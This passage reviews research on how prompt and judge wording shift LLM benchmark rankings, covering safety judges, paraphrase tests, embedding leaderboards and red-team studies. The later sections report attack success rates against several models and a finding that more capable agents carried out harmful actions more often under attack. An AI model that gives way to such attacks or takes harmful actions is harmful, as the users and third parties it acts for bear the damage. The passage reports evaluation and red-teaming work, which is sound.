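In safety tests, rewording the judge's instructions can change scores substantially while leaving the ranking of models mostly intact. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same answers under 12 sets of instructions. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, but the average tau between rankings was 0.89.

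DeepSeek V3 was the least safe model under all 12 sets of instructions. MiniMax M2 was the safest, though it tied once with GPT-4.1. The reversals mostly involved models with similar results, such as GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Zhang drew new samples from the 400 requests, the order of MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1 also changed with the instructions in about half the samples, so it is much less certain which model is safest than which is least safe.

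Rewording a judge's prompt doesn't change the candidate being tested, so a tester should not take a candidate's lowest score across judge wordings. The tester can instead use the same set of wordings for every candidate and combine the verdicts. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, verdicts reached under at least three of five wordings had correlations of 0.55 to 0.63 with human scores, compared with 0.42 to 0.49 for verdicts under the default wording. Part of this gain may come from leaving out the hardest cases, where no verdict had a majority.

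### Close competitors and favourable prompts

Rankings of many models usually include some with similar scores, so altering the prompts will almost certainly change the order somewhere. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on three benchmarks after replacing words with synonyms or rearranging sentences. On MMLU, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average and rearrangement by 1.6. The leader, gpt-oss-120b, stayed first under both changes, although its lead over Qwen3-235B shrank from 0.6 points to 0.3 or less.

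On SQuAD, Mistral-Large led Gemini 2.5 Flash by 87.0% to 86.6% with the original wording, but Gemini led by 83.7% to 83.2% when words were replaced with synonyms. Gemini also had the higher minimum score across the three versions of the test, so it ranks first by worst-case performance, while Mistral-Large ranks first on the original wording. However, a gap of half a point on 1,000 questions is too small to justify preferring either model.

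Some of the synonyms changed the meaning. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the program changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". The original is the established name of Maslow's theory, so Kostić and colleagues' figures partly measure whether models can recognise a reworded technical term.

The benchmark for the German public sector also shows more reordering among models with similar scores than among those far apart. *MÖVE* tested 15 models on summaries of 850 EU legal documents, using three prompts that range from a generic instruction to a detailed request for four sections. The prompts aren't paraphrases, because the detailed one asks for more. The average tau between rankings was 0.68, and individual models moved by up to seven places. Most movement was in the middle of the table, where a score change of 0.01 to 0.02 on a 0-to-1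 scale could move a model several places. The strongest and weakest groups remained separate.

Rankings change much more when someone can choose a different prompt for each model. *One prompt is not enough* simulates leaderboards for six embedding models on 11 tasks, with about 40 prompts per task. Any of the models can come first if it gets its best prompts and its rivals get their worst, even bge-small, which is last with the default prompts. If bge-large gets its best prompts and its rivals keep the defaults, it still rises from fifth to third.

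This shows that differences between prompts can outweigh differences between models when one party controls all the prompts. It doesn't show that max-min selection could put any of the six first, because under that method each model is scored on its worst prompts. The models are small, with at most 0.6 billion weights, and larger ones may be less sensitive.

### Whether ability predicts robustness

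On ordinary accuracy tests, nominal scores predict the order of worst-case scores fairly well when models differ widely. In the worst-case ranking from *Brittlebench*, 26 of the 28 pairs of models keep their nominal order. In RobustAlpacaEval, where the adversary chooses a wording for each request, 16 of the 21 pairs do.

A model's high score does not reliably predict how much that score will drop when prompts are altered. Cao and colleagues found that results varied more across wordings for Gemma-1.1-7B than for the weaker 2B version. Kostić and colleagues found that robustness did not steadily improve with model size. On MMLU, substituting synonyms lowered the scores of two of the weakest models by less than a point each, but their accuracy was already so low that it could not drop much further.

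Safety attacks measure a different quality from accuracy tests, so good accuracy results are even less informative about safety. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compares three Claude models under the same two families of attack. It counts an attempt as a success if at least four of five judges call the response harmful.

| Model | Successful attacks | Attempts per success |
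|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2.72% | 37 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.76% | 17 |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.19% | 12 |

The newest model, Fable 5.1, is the least robust of the three, although Fable 5 had been a large improvement on Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded three times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5 over both attack families, and 18 times as often under one of them. These success rates are averages over attempts, so they indicate how much work an attacker needs to do. If models are ranked only by their worst response, the three tie, because each gave at least one harmful response.

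Comparisons across developers also find that capability does not reliably predict resistance to attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which draws on a large public competition to attack AI agents, found some tendency for more capable models to resist better, but with many exceptions. For example, o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates, and GPT-4.5 was much more capable than GPT-4o but not correspondingly more robust.

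*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) found no statistically significant correlation between model size and attack success across nine models (−0.12). However, attacks succeeded at least 97% of the time against both the smallest model, with 12 billion weights, and one with a trillion, and success rates this high leave little variation for size to explain.

In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025), the models that produced better travel plans, financial articles and code were also more likely to carry out harmful actions under attack. One possible reason is that harmful actions take skill, so a weaker model may appear safer only because it is less capable, as Qwen3-0.6B-Base did in TamperBench.
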